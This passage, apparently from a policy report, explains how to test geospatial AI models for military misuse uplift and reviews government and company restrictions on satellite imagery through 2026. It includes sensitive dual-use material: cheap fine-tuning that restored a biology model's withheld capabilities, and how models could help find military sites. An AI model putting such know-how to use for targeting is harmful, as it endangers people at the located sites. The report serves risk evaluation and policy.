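5. Measure time, recall, false alarms and cost.
6. Decide before the test which results would change the release.

### Who the attacker is and what it needs

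The profiles below are hypothetical, but they show how much the choice of actor changes the test.

| | State | Armed group | Lone stalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | sharp images every day from its own satellites | free 10 m images and a few purchased sharp ones | the victim's photographs |
| Skills | hundreds of analysts and engineers | two people who can run published software | can use a chatbot |
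| Goal | monitor thousands of sites | find a few poorly defended fixed sites | find one home |
| Budget for adapting a model | 10,000 labels, 10,000 GPU hours | 200 labels, 100 GPU hours | none |
| Main thing to measure | hours of labour saved | sites found | distance from the home |

A state's analysts would find most sites eventually without a model, so a test that counted only sites found would miss most of what the state gains from using one. Speaking as director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), Whitworth (2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*) said that an Army team of 20 had used Maven targeting software to match a cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. This comparison is a poor measure of uplift because it also reflects two decades of other improvements, and Whitworth did not say how performance was measured. Still, it shows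 that a state may value a model mainly for letting fewer people do the same work.

The attacker's profile determines which tasks to test. An armed group needs to search a region and perhaps work out which substation feeds a town. A navy needs to find the same ship again several hours later. A stalker needs only to work out where photographs were taken. Each task should have its own score and run from raw images to a checked answer, because an attacker would act on that answer rather than on the tiles a model flags.

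NIST warns that testers may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge. A former military image analyst could at least tell testers where their attacker profile is unrealistic.

### Which baseline answers which question

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| People with ordinary tools | How much have these models helped this actor overall? |
| People with the best public model | What would this release add? |
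| Experts without the model | Can the model replace scarce skill? |
| The model working alone | Are the people in the test using it well? |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used all of these except the best-public-model comparison. In the study, 57 novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, some with several language models and some with only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes the increase as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had an expert baseline, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have made the novices look better than they were.

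A baseline can be so strong that it hides a model's contribution. On one virology task, every participant received the scientific paper that described the main method, and novices without language models scored 58%, while those with them scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed most of the work a model could have helped with. A geospatial tester could make the same mistake by giving the control group a map with the test sites already marked. The opposite mistake is to withhold from the control group something the actor has, such as Iran's half-metre images.

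"Ordinary tools" also needs a written definition and a date, because search engines now put AI answers above their results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked both those answers and chatbots on the control group's devices. A baseline without any chatbot would be unrealistic for a stalker in 2026, but a government might still want one to measure how much AI has changed the danger since 2020.

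It is also unclear which public model is best. Corley and colleagues point out that the field has no shared evaluation software that every developer runs, so the tester cannot tell from published scores. The tester therefore has to run several strong public models on the actual task and give each the same fine-tuning budget as the new model.

### Bringing out what the model can do

Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model. For an open model, this has to include fine-tuning, because an attacker can fine-tune the model too.

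Restoring a capability that developers tried to keep out of a model can cost very little. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left a large class of viruses out of the training data as a precaution. After less than one GPU hour of fine-tuning on related viruses, the model predicted the sequences of a species it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training. On a harder test, predicting the effects of mutations, 29 GPU hours raised the average correlation with laboratory results from 0.03 to 0.16, which is still weak but close to the score of a model whose developers had left nothing out. At a hypothetical price of $3 per GPU hour, the first result would cost about $2 and the second less than $90.

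A test result is hard to interpret without the budget for adapting the model. The budget should list labels and staff time as well as computing, and the tester should report performance at several levels of spending. If a detector finds 5 of 20 sites as released, 12 after 10 GPU hours of adaptation and 13 after 1,000, an armed group could get nearly the same performance as a state. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) identifies further costs of converting a civilian model to military use, such as testing it and fitting it to existing defence systems. Some armed forces already adapt models quickly. Whitworth said one of NGA's field systems could train a model for a unit's needs in hours or days instead of months.

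Testers should also try sharper images than the developer used. A hangar that covers 24 pixels at 10 m covers 9,600 at 0.5 m, so a model trained on the coarser images may at first perform poorly on the sharper ones. Fine-tuning on a few hundred sharp examples might fix this. If so, testing only on the coarser images would badly understate the danger.

The same goes for other software. In a RAND Europe presentation, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) warns that the risk from specialised biological tools changes fundamentally when users connect them to general-purpose AI that plans and repeats the work. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, likewise describes such tools as parts of increasingly automated workflows. A language model that can write code, order images and run a detector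 might supply the engineering skill that the armed group in the table lacks, and a test of the detector alone would miss this.

Capability tests of hosted models should run with the safeguards switched off, as Hong and colleagues arranged for the language models in their trial. A second test with them switched on shows how much the safeguards help.

A test may underestimate a model's capability because the participants use it poorly. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the best language model working alone scored 49% on one problem set, while novices using such models scored 25%. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of participants with language models never uploaded an image to them, although all participants had received four hours of training. A determined attacker would have months to learn. Testers can allow for this by training participants on practice regions first and reporting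 the model's own score beside theirs.

### An invented trial

Suppose a developer wants to know what a new model would add to an armed group's capabilities. In its test, analysts have eight hours to search a region that contains 20 test sites, using one of three sets of tools. The figures are invented.

| Tools | Sites found | Recall | Time per site found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 4 of 20 | 20% | 120 minutes |
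| Best model already public | 11 of 20 | 55% | 44 minutes |
| Candidate model | 13 of 20 | 65% | 37 minutes |

The candidate model's gain is 9 sites over ordinary tools and 2 over the best public model. The developer's release decision depends on the 2-site gain, while a defence ministry deciding whether to hide or move its equipment has to consider the 9-site gain.

Twenty sites are enough to establish the larger gain but far too few for the smaller one. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of sites found with two sets of tools, and each set has n chances to find a site, the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference is

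margin = 1.96 · √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ].

For the candidate and the public model, the margin is 0.30, or about 6 sites, so the true gain could plausibly be anything from 8 more sites to 4 fewer. The gain over ordinary tools is clearly above zero because it exceeds its margin of about 5.5 sites.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a trial needs roughly

n = 7.84 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

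chances with each set of tools. That is about 15 for a rise from 20% to 65%, but about 370 for a rise from 55% to 65%. If each analyst searches for 20 sites, 370 chances would take 19 analysts per group.

In practice the number would be higher, because analysts differ in skill, as the Missouri novices did. Even a slight correlation (0.05) among the same analyst's results would nearly double the number, to about 37 analysts per group. Adding analysts also cannot make up for too few sites, because if they all search for the same 20, the result may depend on two or three that happen to suit the candidate.

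A small trial is more informative if each analyst uses both models, in different regions and in random order, which removes most of the effect of differences in skill. Geospatial testers can also run both detectors through the same interface, so that neither the analysts nor the person scoring their answers knows which model produced the list. This is an advantage over the biology trials, whose participants always knew whether they had a language model.

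Evaluators should run a pilot first to set the difficulty. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the language-model group to complete the main sequence, but only 6.6% and 5.2% did. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A site search would have the same problem if ordinary tools found none of the 20 sites or all of them.

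### Measuring more than the number of sites

Counting only the sites people find can miss a large benefit. The Missouri novices found about as many sites as the unaided students, but in a fraction of the time. A tester should record when each site is found, and how far people get with sites they never fully confirm. In the laboratory trial, participants with language models were ahead of those without them at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, though no more of them finished. For a site search, the steps might be narrowing the region, flagging the right tile, and naming the type of site.

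False alarms matter as much to some attackers as correct finds do. Suppose the group with the candidate model reports 13 real sites and 40 wrong ones, while the group with the public model reports 11 real sites and 2 wrong ones. An attacker who sends a drone to every reported site would do much better with the public model. Analysts should also state their confidence in each report, since an attacker could act only on the surest ones. Selecting reports this way may help less than it seems, because people are often confident but wrong. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with language models who said they were 100% confident scored only about 45%.

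Finally, the tester adds up the cost of images, labels, computing and working hours. A model that finds two more sites but needs images costing ten times as much may be too expensive for an armed group but easy for a state to afford.

### Small gains over successive releases

Suppose every developer follows the rule that a model may be released if it adds fewer than 3 sites over the best public model. The candidate in the invented trial adds 2, so it passes. It then becomes the best public model, and the next three releases pass in the same way, each compared with the one before it.

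| Release | Sites found | Gain over best public model | Gain over original ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 2 | 9 |
| Second | 15 | 2 | 11 |
| Third | 17 | 2 | 13 |
| Fourth | 19 | 2 | 15 |

The best public tool now finds 19 sites, up from 11, although no release has broken the rule. Testers can catch this cumulative increase by comparing every new model with the same frozen, dated set of ordinary tools. If the ceiling were 12 sites over the frozen tools, the third release would exceed it.

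The right response to the alarm is less clear. Withholding the third model would protect only 2 sites, because the second model is already public, and the third model's developer could fairly complain of being held responsible for other developers' releases. A cumulative ceiling is more useful for showing that governments should protect exposed sites, or that developers need a common policy, than for judging whichever model happens to cross it.

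### Fixing the rule before the test

A developer who sees the results first can nearly always find a reason to release. Medical researchers guard against this by registering their plans in advance. Hong and colleagues registered their trial before participants began and their statistical plan before anyone learned who had been in which group. They lowered one success threshold after the trial ended, but they were still blind to the groups and disclosed the change in the paper. That is a reasonable way to handle an unforeseen change.

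The rule should refer to the range of plausible gains, since the best estimate alone can mislead. Suppose a developer will withhold open weights if the candidate model adds 4 or more sites. With 20 chances per group, an average gain of 2 sites has a range from 4 fewer to 8 more, so the test cannot show whether the gain reaches 4. The rule has to cover this case, for example by having the developer offer only hosted access while testing continues. With 37 analysts per group, the same average gain would have a range of about 0.6 to 3.4, entirely below the threshold.

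Setting the threshold is a matter of judgment, not calculation. One sensible choice is the point where a gain changes what the actor can do. For example, if aircraft at a base move every 24 hours, cutting a search from 30 hours to 20 makes an attack possible, while a further cut to 10 may change little.

Biologists have a less laborious way to decide which models to test in full. For the Global Risk Index, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed 1,131 AI tools and scored 57 of the most advanced. According to Zakaria, the score combines capabilities relevant to misuse with the tool's maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of the 57 were rated red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning they warrant case-by-case follow-up.

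A similar score for geospatial models could combine training labels, image sharpness and how easy the software is to run. It could leave out training compute, since GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute predicts capability even for specialised biological tools.

Such a score measures something different from uplift. Over 60% of the red biological tools are open source. This raises their scores because more people can misuse them, but it also means that restricting them now would achieve little.

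### How to avoid producing a target list

A careless evaluation could produce a verified list of military sites and a model tuned to find more. Testers can reduce this risk by using harmless substitutes. Hong and colleagues had participants make a laboratory virus that carries a gene for a glowing protein instead of a dangerous virus. Geospatial testers can use archived images of military sites that have since closed or disappeared. These images show real equipment, but the answers reveal only its former locations.

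| Task | Harmless stand-in | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Search | closed or demolished sites in old images | the model may have seen them on public maps |
| Tracking | ferries and research ships whose owners agree | they keep to a route and do not try to escape |
| Infrastructure | a network whose operator has agreed and holds the correct map | well-documented networks may be easier to trace |
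| Geolocation | photographs that the testers take in public places | public places have more signs and more pictures online than a private street |

Most of these stand-ins make the task too easy, so a low score is fairly reassuring, while a high one may exaggerate the danger. Stand-ins can also understate the danger. In tests by Wei and colleagues, fine-tuning carried over well to species closely related to the training examples but poorly to more distant ones. In one family of viruses, 2,000 training steps brought no significant improvement on a distant group. A detector for satellite images may behave similarly, although genetic sequences are a different kind of data. If testers tune a model on airfields and then measure it on radar sites, it may fail where an attacker with a few radar examples would succeed.

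A small classified test could show how much results on stand-in sites differ from results on real ones. Government analysts with clearance would run the same model on a few active sites and compare its recall with the public result. If the model found 65% of the stand-ins and 40% of the real sites, later evaluators could use the difference to interpret their own scores. NIST sees a role for government agencies in studying sensitive misuse risks in classified settings.

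To limit who knows where the test sites are, one person can choose them and keep the coordinates, while the analysts receive images with the location data removed. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the researchers who collected the data had no access to most of the correct answers. Without coordinates, however, analysts cannot consult road maps or older images as a real searcher would. Another option is to let analysts use everything inside a closed system that records their answers and prevents copying.

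During a test, the model may flag a real active site that was not part of the test. Someone with clearance should screen the region beforehand, and the test plan should specify who deletes any accidental finds.

Published results should give totals, ranges and costs, without maps or example images. Even totals can reveal too much when a group is small. If the test contained only one snow-covered site, a separate score for snow would reveal whether the model found it. RAND plans to publish summaries from its new observatory of biological tools and reserve the full assessments for trusted governments. Outside researchers could not check the details, so a geospatial evaluator who does the same should let an independent auditor see everything.

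### What accreditation of imagery models tests

NGA already accredits AI models for satellite images. NGA (2024) announced the pilot programme and said that accreditation evaluates whether a programme's development and test procedures are sound. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) quotes Whitworth's reason, which is that correct identification of a target determines whether the United States later has to apologise for a strike. By May 2025 the agency had set criteria for a model card, a standard document describing a model, and had accredited two models. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency now invites companies to put their models through a 90-day process, which may help them win government contracts.

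This shows that an outside body can assess other organisations' imagery models on a fixed timetable, and a misuse evaluator could copy the model card and the schedule. The standard of success has to be different, because NGA wants to know whether a model is reliable enough for its own side, while a misuse test measures how much a hostile user would gain. A detector with very low precision would presumably do badly with NGA but could still save an attacker a lot of work.

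Accreditation could add to the danger if NGA published the name of an accredited model with open weights, because other armies would then learn which free model works best.

### Three objections to testing

Testing can create the capability it is meant to measure. A tester who fine-tunes a model to find missile batteries has made a missile-battery detector. How much this matters depends on how hard the work is to repeat. If it takes $90 and a public dataset, any attacker can do the same, and the tester's copy adds little risk. If it takes rare labels and months of effort, the copy is worth stealing, so the testers should use stand-ins for as long as possible, keep the tuned model on an isolated machine and delete it afterwards. The results can also attract attention. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their paper and leave out operational detail because of it.

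Cost is a more serious problem for small teams. Comparing two models with 37 analysts in each group, each working eight hours, takes 592 hours of work. At $50 an hour, that costs $29,600, which is more than most university groups could afford and about eleven times what Ai2 paid for the final training run of its current OlmoEarth model.

Most models do not need such a trial. A developer can start with a short questionnaire. RAND is planning a similar online calculator for biological tools, which it says will not function as a safety certificate. If the answers raise concern, the next step is an automated comparison with the best public models. This requires no analysts, and testing can usually end there if the model does no better than existing ones after equal fine-tuning. NIST accepts that its practices may vary with a developer's size and resources. For the few models that need a full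 trial, a shared testing body could run the ordinary-tools and public-model groups once and compare several candidates with them. It would need new sites regularly, since developers could otherwise tune their models to the old ones.

The last objection, that a finding of no uplift proves little, has some support from the history of biological testing. An early RAND study found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Zhang and colleagues later found large gains with newer models, although on computer-based problems rather than attack planning. The null result in the laboratory trial came from models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

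A null result can still rule out a large effect if the trial is big enough. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five of their laboratory tasks after the fact, their best estimate was that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The upper limit was about 2.6, which is useful to a government that feared a tenfold increase. In the invented trial, by contrast, a candidate that equalled the public model's 11 sites could still be about 6 sites better or worse.

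It also helps to include a comparison where testers expect a clear difference. In the invented trial, the public model beat ordinary tools by 7 sites, which shows that the test could detect a useful model. If that gap had been missing too, the most likely explanation would be that the sites were too hard, the analysts poorly trained or the fine-tuning too weak, and the developer should fix the test before relying on it. A sound null result still applies only to one actor with particular images and a particular budget, so cheaper half-metre images could make it obsolete even if the model never changed.

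## How governments and companies have restricted satellite imagery

Governments were restricting satellite images decades before anyone worried about the models trained on them. Their controls limit how sharp an image is, which place and period it shows, who can buy it, or whether it is sold at all. Nearly all of these controls are weakened because other countries have satellites too.

### A cap on the sharpness of images of Israel

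The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1996, stops American companies from distributing images of Israel sharper than those available from non-American sources. According to KeepTrack, a satellite-tracking website, it is the only restriction in US law on images of a single country. For many years the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses American imaging satellites, set the resolution limit at 2 m. In 2020 it relaxed this to 0.4 m, after acknowledging that twelve companies in eight countries already offered better images.

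The change allowed American images to show much more detail. A vehicle measuring 7 m by 3.5 m covers about 6 pixels at 2 m resolution and about 150 at 0.4 m. But France's Pléiades satellites had been supplying half-metre images since about 2012, so for about eight years customers could buy French images that showed vehicles in Israel. The amendment bases the cap on what others sell, but officials were slow to compare products and the cap didn't change until they did. In the meantime, American companies lost business because of a cap that hid little.

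### Shutter control, and buying up the pictures instead

Shutter control restricts images of particular places at particular times. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 requires American satellite operators to hold a licence, and the licences let the government order a company to stop collecting or distributing images of an area. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism*, written during the war in Afghanistan, describes the procedure at the time, which required key members of the president's cabinet to agree first that national security or foreign policy was in danger.

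News organisations objected that such an order would be prior restraint, or censorship before publication, which the US Supreme Court has almost always held unconstitutional. The Radio-Television News Directors Association promised to go to court the first time the government used the power. According to *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, the government is largely safe from such a challenge because the order would go to a satellite company and not to a publisher. The government has never formally invoked shutter control, so no court has settled the question.

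In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to all the images that the company Space Imaging took of Afghanistan and the surrounding area. The company's Ikonos satellite, with a resolution of about 1 m, was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in such detail. This is called preclusive buying, an old tactic of economic warfare that the United States had earlier used to keep tungsten from Nazi Germany.

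Space Imaging's representative described the deal as an ordinary business transaction, while Reporters Without Borders called it disguised censorship. The timing partly supports the critics. Nieman Reports cites a Guardian report that the Pentagon backdated the decision, having made it on 10 October, soon after news organisations had tried to buy images of a place where bombing had reportedly killed many civilians.

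The purchase still left gaps. A partly Israeli-owned company continued to sell images with a resolution of about 2.5 to 3 m, roughly two weeks after taking them. Old Ikonos images also remained useful. The Pentagon released video of an apparently successful strike on military jets at Kabul airport. The aircraft were in fact three derelict cargo planes, which an analyst found in exactly the same positions in an Ikonos picture taken 18 months earlier.

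Preclusive buying worked as well as it did because there was one main seller. A government trying it now would have to pay companies in many countries, including some that would rather sell to its enemies.

### Checking each request

Germany's Satellite Data Security Act of 2007 requires companies to check how sensitive a request for high-grade satellite data is before delivering the data. The check covers who is asking, where the data would go, which area the images show, how detailed they are and how soon after collection the customer would receive them. If the combination is sensitive, the company needs permission from the federal export-control office.

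This is more precise than closing a whole region. A seller can provide an insurer with a month-old picture of a flooded field and still refuse an unknown buyer this morning's picture of an air base. The weakness is that the seller has to know who the buyer really is. Molfar's staff used a false identity to get an offer of Maxar images, and might have deceived a German seller too. Customer checks also don't restrict access to free Sentinel images.

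### The availability test of 2020

NOAA rewrote its licensing rule in 2020 with foreign competition as the starting point. Officials compare the images a proposed satellite system could take with those customers can already get, and use that comparison to place the system in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Who already offers substantially the same images? | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
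| 1 | sources outside US licensing, such as foreign companies | basic licence conditions only, with no shutter control |
| 2 | only other companies with US licences | order temporary limits on collection or distribution |
| 3 | nobody | order temporary limits, and add special conditions for up to three years |

The US government gives up the power to order an American company to restrict a picture if a French company sells an equivalent one, because the order would protect nobody. The same reasoning applies to uplift. According to CJR, where the government keeps the power, any restriction has to cover the "smallest area" and last for the "shortest period necessary".

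Deciding whether two images are equivalent requires comparing how often they are taken and how quickly they are delivered, as well as how sharp they are. Many foreign satellites take sharper pictures than Planet's 3 m ones, but no other commercial fleet photographs most of the world's land once a day. Daily coverage, more than sharpness, let Lewis and Eveleth find the Chinese missile silos. If two companies sell identical images of a port, one after three hours and the other after three days, only the first would help someone follow a ship.

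### Blurring that points to what it hides

Some map services blur sensitive places instead of withholding images of the whole area. This can be worse than doing nothing, because the blurring shows which places are sensitive. In December 2018, the Federation of American Scientists reported that the Russian service Yandex Maps had blurred more than 300 sites in Israel and Turkey, including airfields, bunkers and barracks. Some of the sites had attracted little attention before. Anyone could locate them by the blurring and then see what they looked like on an unblurred map.

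An adversary can infer from a ban on images of one valley that the valley is worth looking at. A ban covering half a country reveals little, but it also deprives everyone else of a lot of imagery, including images of hospitals, villages and farms. Such a broad ban also conflicts with the American principle of restricting the smallest possible area.

### From four days to indefinite withholding

Planet normally delivers its images within hours. On 6 March 2026, a week into the Gulf war, it announced that it would delay new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by 96 hours. The delay did not cover Iran, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar.

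A few days later, Planet extended the delay to 14 days and expanded it to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (Arana, 2026) dates the change to 10 March; other reports put it a day earlier or later. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government but did not say whether any US officials had asked for the change.

On 4 April the delay became indefinite. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reports that Planet withheld images dating back to 9 March and expected to continue until the conflict ended, but would release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. This time Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite companies to withhold images voluntarily.

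Its main American competitor, Vantor (formerly Maxar), says it received no such request. Vantor has long refused to distribute images of US and allied bases, and in wartime it also limits who can order new images or buy existing ones of places where allied forces are operating. It says it makes these decisions independently. Both companies' accounts may be true, since officials had little reason to request restrictions that Vantor already imposed.

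Requests like this put considerable pressure on satellite companies. Some get as much as 59% of their revenue from US defence and intelligence customers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Rudich, 2026). With a voluntary request, the government also does not have to show that it has chosen the smallest area or the shortest period, as it would with a formal order, and news organisations have no order to challenge.

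Planet had previously held images back for 30 days during the war in Gaza. In 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory. Nathaniel Raymond, who directs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the 2026 limits were "business as usual" and that the main difference was that the public knew about them. But no earlier restriction had covered so large an area for so long.

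In early July, Planet restored access to the withheld archive. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) describes about 250,000 high-resolution images taken from 9 March onwards, which showed damage at nearly 800 Iranian military sites. The trade publication SatNews also reported the restoration in *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). Restrictions nevertheless continued. The United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July, and two days later Rudich described limits that reached well beyond the war zone, to Cyprus, Crete, Djibouti, South Sudan and an air base in California.

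### Europe delays its free images

The European Union followed with a narrower measure. On 13 July, its Council decided to delay the release of Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman, near the Strait of Hormuz, until 24 hours after they are taken. Al Arabiya's *EU grants US request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) reports that American officials had requested the delay on 26 May. The Council said it wanted to stop other states or armed groups from using the images to threaten the EU, its members or their allies.

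Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* points out that the public documents contain no evidence that anyone had used Sentinel images in this way. The law behind Copernicus, the EU programme that runs the Sentinel satellites, has always allowed security exceptions to its open-data policy, but few users had planned for one.

Sentinel-1 images came out in under three hours on average during most of 2023. A ship can travel eight times as far in 24 hours as in three, so the area it could be in is 64 times as large. The delay therefore protects moving ships fairly well, while researchers who study oil spills or shipping patterns wait only a day longer. Alexander Gunkel, who runs the mapping company Space4Good, similarly argues that 24 hours may be enough to turn operational intelligence into historical evidence.

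The lack of an end date is harder to defend. The European Commission says only that the delay will last as long as necessary. The Council of the EU (2026) gives the boundary of the area in an annex to its decision, so Geoawesome is mistaken when it also complains that the EU has not published it. Users lack a review date and an explanation of what would have to change for the delay to end.

### How things stand in December 2026

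The restrictions have loosened since the summer, but some remain. On 6 October, the reseller Apollo Mapping told customers in *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options* that the zones where it could not deliver sharp images had shrunk significantly as tensions eased. Some of those zones had been in Europe and North America. By November, Planet had partly restored access to new images of the Middle East, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

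Headlines from late November and early December that suggest new restrictions go back to a single opinion piece, which the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs published in The New York Times on 11 November. Ballinger and Toombs describe limits that had been in place for much of the year and that also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised the piece the next day, and Militarnyi did so on 29 November. *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) followed on 2 December and adds no new restriction.

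The EU may since have restricted images of a much larger area than the part of the Gulf of Oman named in July. Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), an AFP story of 5 November, refers to EU restrictions on images of the Middle East, but it is unclear whether this is a new measure or a loose description of the old one. The EU has certainly maintained its means of imposing such restrictions. On 28 September, the Council of the EU announced in *Council strengthens EU space threat response architecture* (2026) that it had reinforced the arrangement through which the American request had come.

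The United States could impose more controls. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. The government is these companies' largest customer, so it could use contract terms to get most of the effect of shutter control without the legal risk.

### Is two weeks long enough?

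The security argument for a delay is that a same-day image can show an attacker where aircraft are parked, which radars are still standing and where soldiers are camped. Planet said it wanted to keep anyone from using its images to target allied personnel and civilians, and few of its critics object to that aim.

Sam Lair, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, accepts it too, but told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and that the reasoning for an indefinite hold was weak. A rough model shows where Lair is right. Suppose equipment stays in one place for an average time and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there when the image comes out is

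P(still there) = exp(−delay / average stay).

| Average stay | 24-hour delay | 4-day delay | 14-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 61% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 7 days | 87% | 56% | 14% |
| 30 days | 97% | 88% | 63% |
| never moves | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A two-week delay is long enough for a launcher that moves every couple of days, but not for a missile battery that typically stays a month, which would still be in place nearly two-thirds of the time. This supports a longer delay but not an indefinite one, since the chance that the battery is still there falls to 5% after 90 days.

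An indefinite hold also conceals damage and repairs at fixed sites. Iran had its own satellites, so this concealment would have mattered more against an enemy without any.

The decision to include Iran itself is especially hard to explain as protection against targeting, because Iran can find out which of its own buildings have been hit without an American company's images. The restriction may still have had some purpose, since images of Iran could reveal an American rescue mission or special forces on the ground. But it mainly affected outsiders who wanted to know what the bombing had done. Lair and Bill Greer, a former Maxar project manager, suspect that the real motive was to avoid embarrassment, though neither has direct evidence of what officials intended.

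There was also no public evidence that Iranian forces were using images from any American satellite company, CJR reported in May. This does not rule out such use. Intelligence agencies may know more than they publish, images can pass through resellers, and MizarVision's pre-war pictures may have come from Western satellites. But the specific accusations about Iran's wartime supply of images concern Chinese, Russian and Iranian satellites, which an American delay does not affect.

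### What outsiders could no longer check

On 28 February a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how journalists combined satellite images of the damage with video of the missile and concluded that an American Tomahawk was probably responsible. President Trump denied it. News organisations later reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the journalists.

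The first reports came out before Planet's delay began. The investigator Benjamin Strick says independent checks matter most 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while people still dispute what happened. Even the original 96-hour delay is longer than that. But images are also most valuable to an attacker during those few days. Carlos Gonzalez of Bellingcat takes a more moderate view and says a two-week delay mainly reduces certainty. Investigators can still publish, but they have to qualify their findings until the images arrive.

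Releasing selected images in the public interest lets the company, or the government that pays it, influence which claims outsiders can check, even if it looks like a good compromise. In 2001, Space Imaging had released only one before-and-after picture of Afghanistan by the time Nieman Reports went to press. The Pentagon had approved the picture, which showed a precise strike that left nearby homes intact. Vantor's free releases early in the 2026 war mostly showed damage to Iranian sites.

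Journalists found substitutes. Airbus sold single images for a few hundred dollars, and resellers in Australia, South Korea and Germany offered pictures from other countries' satellites. Bloomberg used free Sentinel images to find tankers that were probably loading at Iran's main oil terminal, and Reuters used them to identify a suspected oil spill covering dozens of square kilometres. Bellingcat mapped bomb damage with Sentinel-1 radar. One team investigating strikes on oil depots in Tehran modelled smoke plumes and winds from weather-satellite data and matched them with videos from the ground.

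A restriction meant to deny satellite images to Iran left American reporters relying on images that Iran had released. The Washington Post used them to review damage to American bases and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 sites, far more than American officials had acknowledged. The Post's checks make the count credible for the sites it covers, but Iran had no reason to publish images of strikes that missed. The reporters also found ten damaged structures in older Planet images that were missing from the Iranian set.

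None of these sources replaces daily images of everywhere. Reporters have to decide where to look before they can order a picture from Airbus, whereas Planet's archive let Bellingcat find things it hadn't known about. Coarse free images show that a neighbourhood is in ruins, but often not what kind of buildings stood there or what weapon destroyed them. Aid groups have the same trouble when working out what displaced people need. The release of the archive in July came too late to help them, though it was still useful to historians.

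### Buyers who go elsewhere

*EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman*, a summary of reporting by SpaceNews, says that some energy traders, insurers and shipping companies moved to European operators instead of waiting for Planet and Vantor images to become available again. It adds that the European delay then made it harder for those operators to present themselves as an independent alternative.

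Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, says that when American companies stopped supplying images, competitors, some of them Chinese, quickly offered pictures of the same places. The 2020 rule was meant to prevent this. If O'Connell is right, the restriction meant that American companies lost customers and foreign ones gained influence over who sees what, while an enemy with money could still buy images. The public evidence is statements like his rather than sales figures, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

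Greer's non-profit, Common Space, plans a satellite for humanitarian groups and journalists, and wants to base it in a country outside American control so that no government can switch it off. The group has yet to find a country or raise the money, and it would still have to keep hostile users out. Landsat, one of the free alternatives, is becoming less secure because the Trump administration has cut funding for the next mission and asked NASA to study whether companies could take it over. A takeover could expose Landsat to the same pressure as Planet.

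### What carries over to models

Parts of this experience apply directly to geospatial models. An availability test suits them well because restricting one model achieves little if an equivalent is free to download. The test would need regular updates, or it would become outdated, as the 2 m cap on images of Israel did. It would also have to compare what users can do with each model, because comparing only size or sharpness could treat very different tools as equivalent. A company that runs a model on its own computers can check customers and requests much as a German satellite company does, and it can face the same informal pressure from a government that is also its largest customer.

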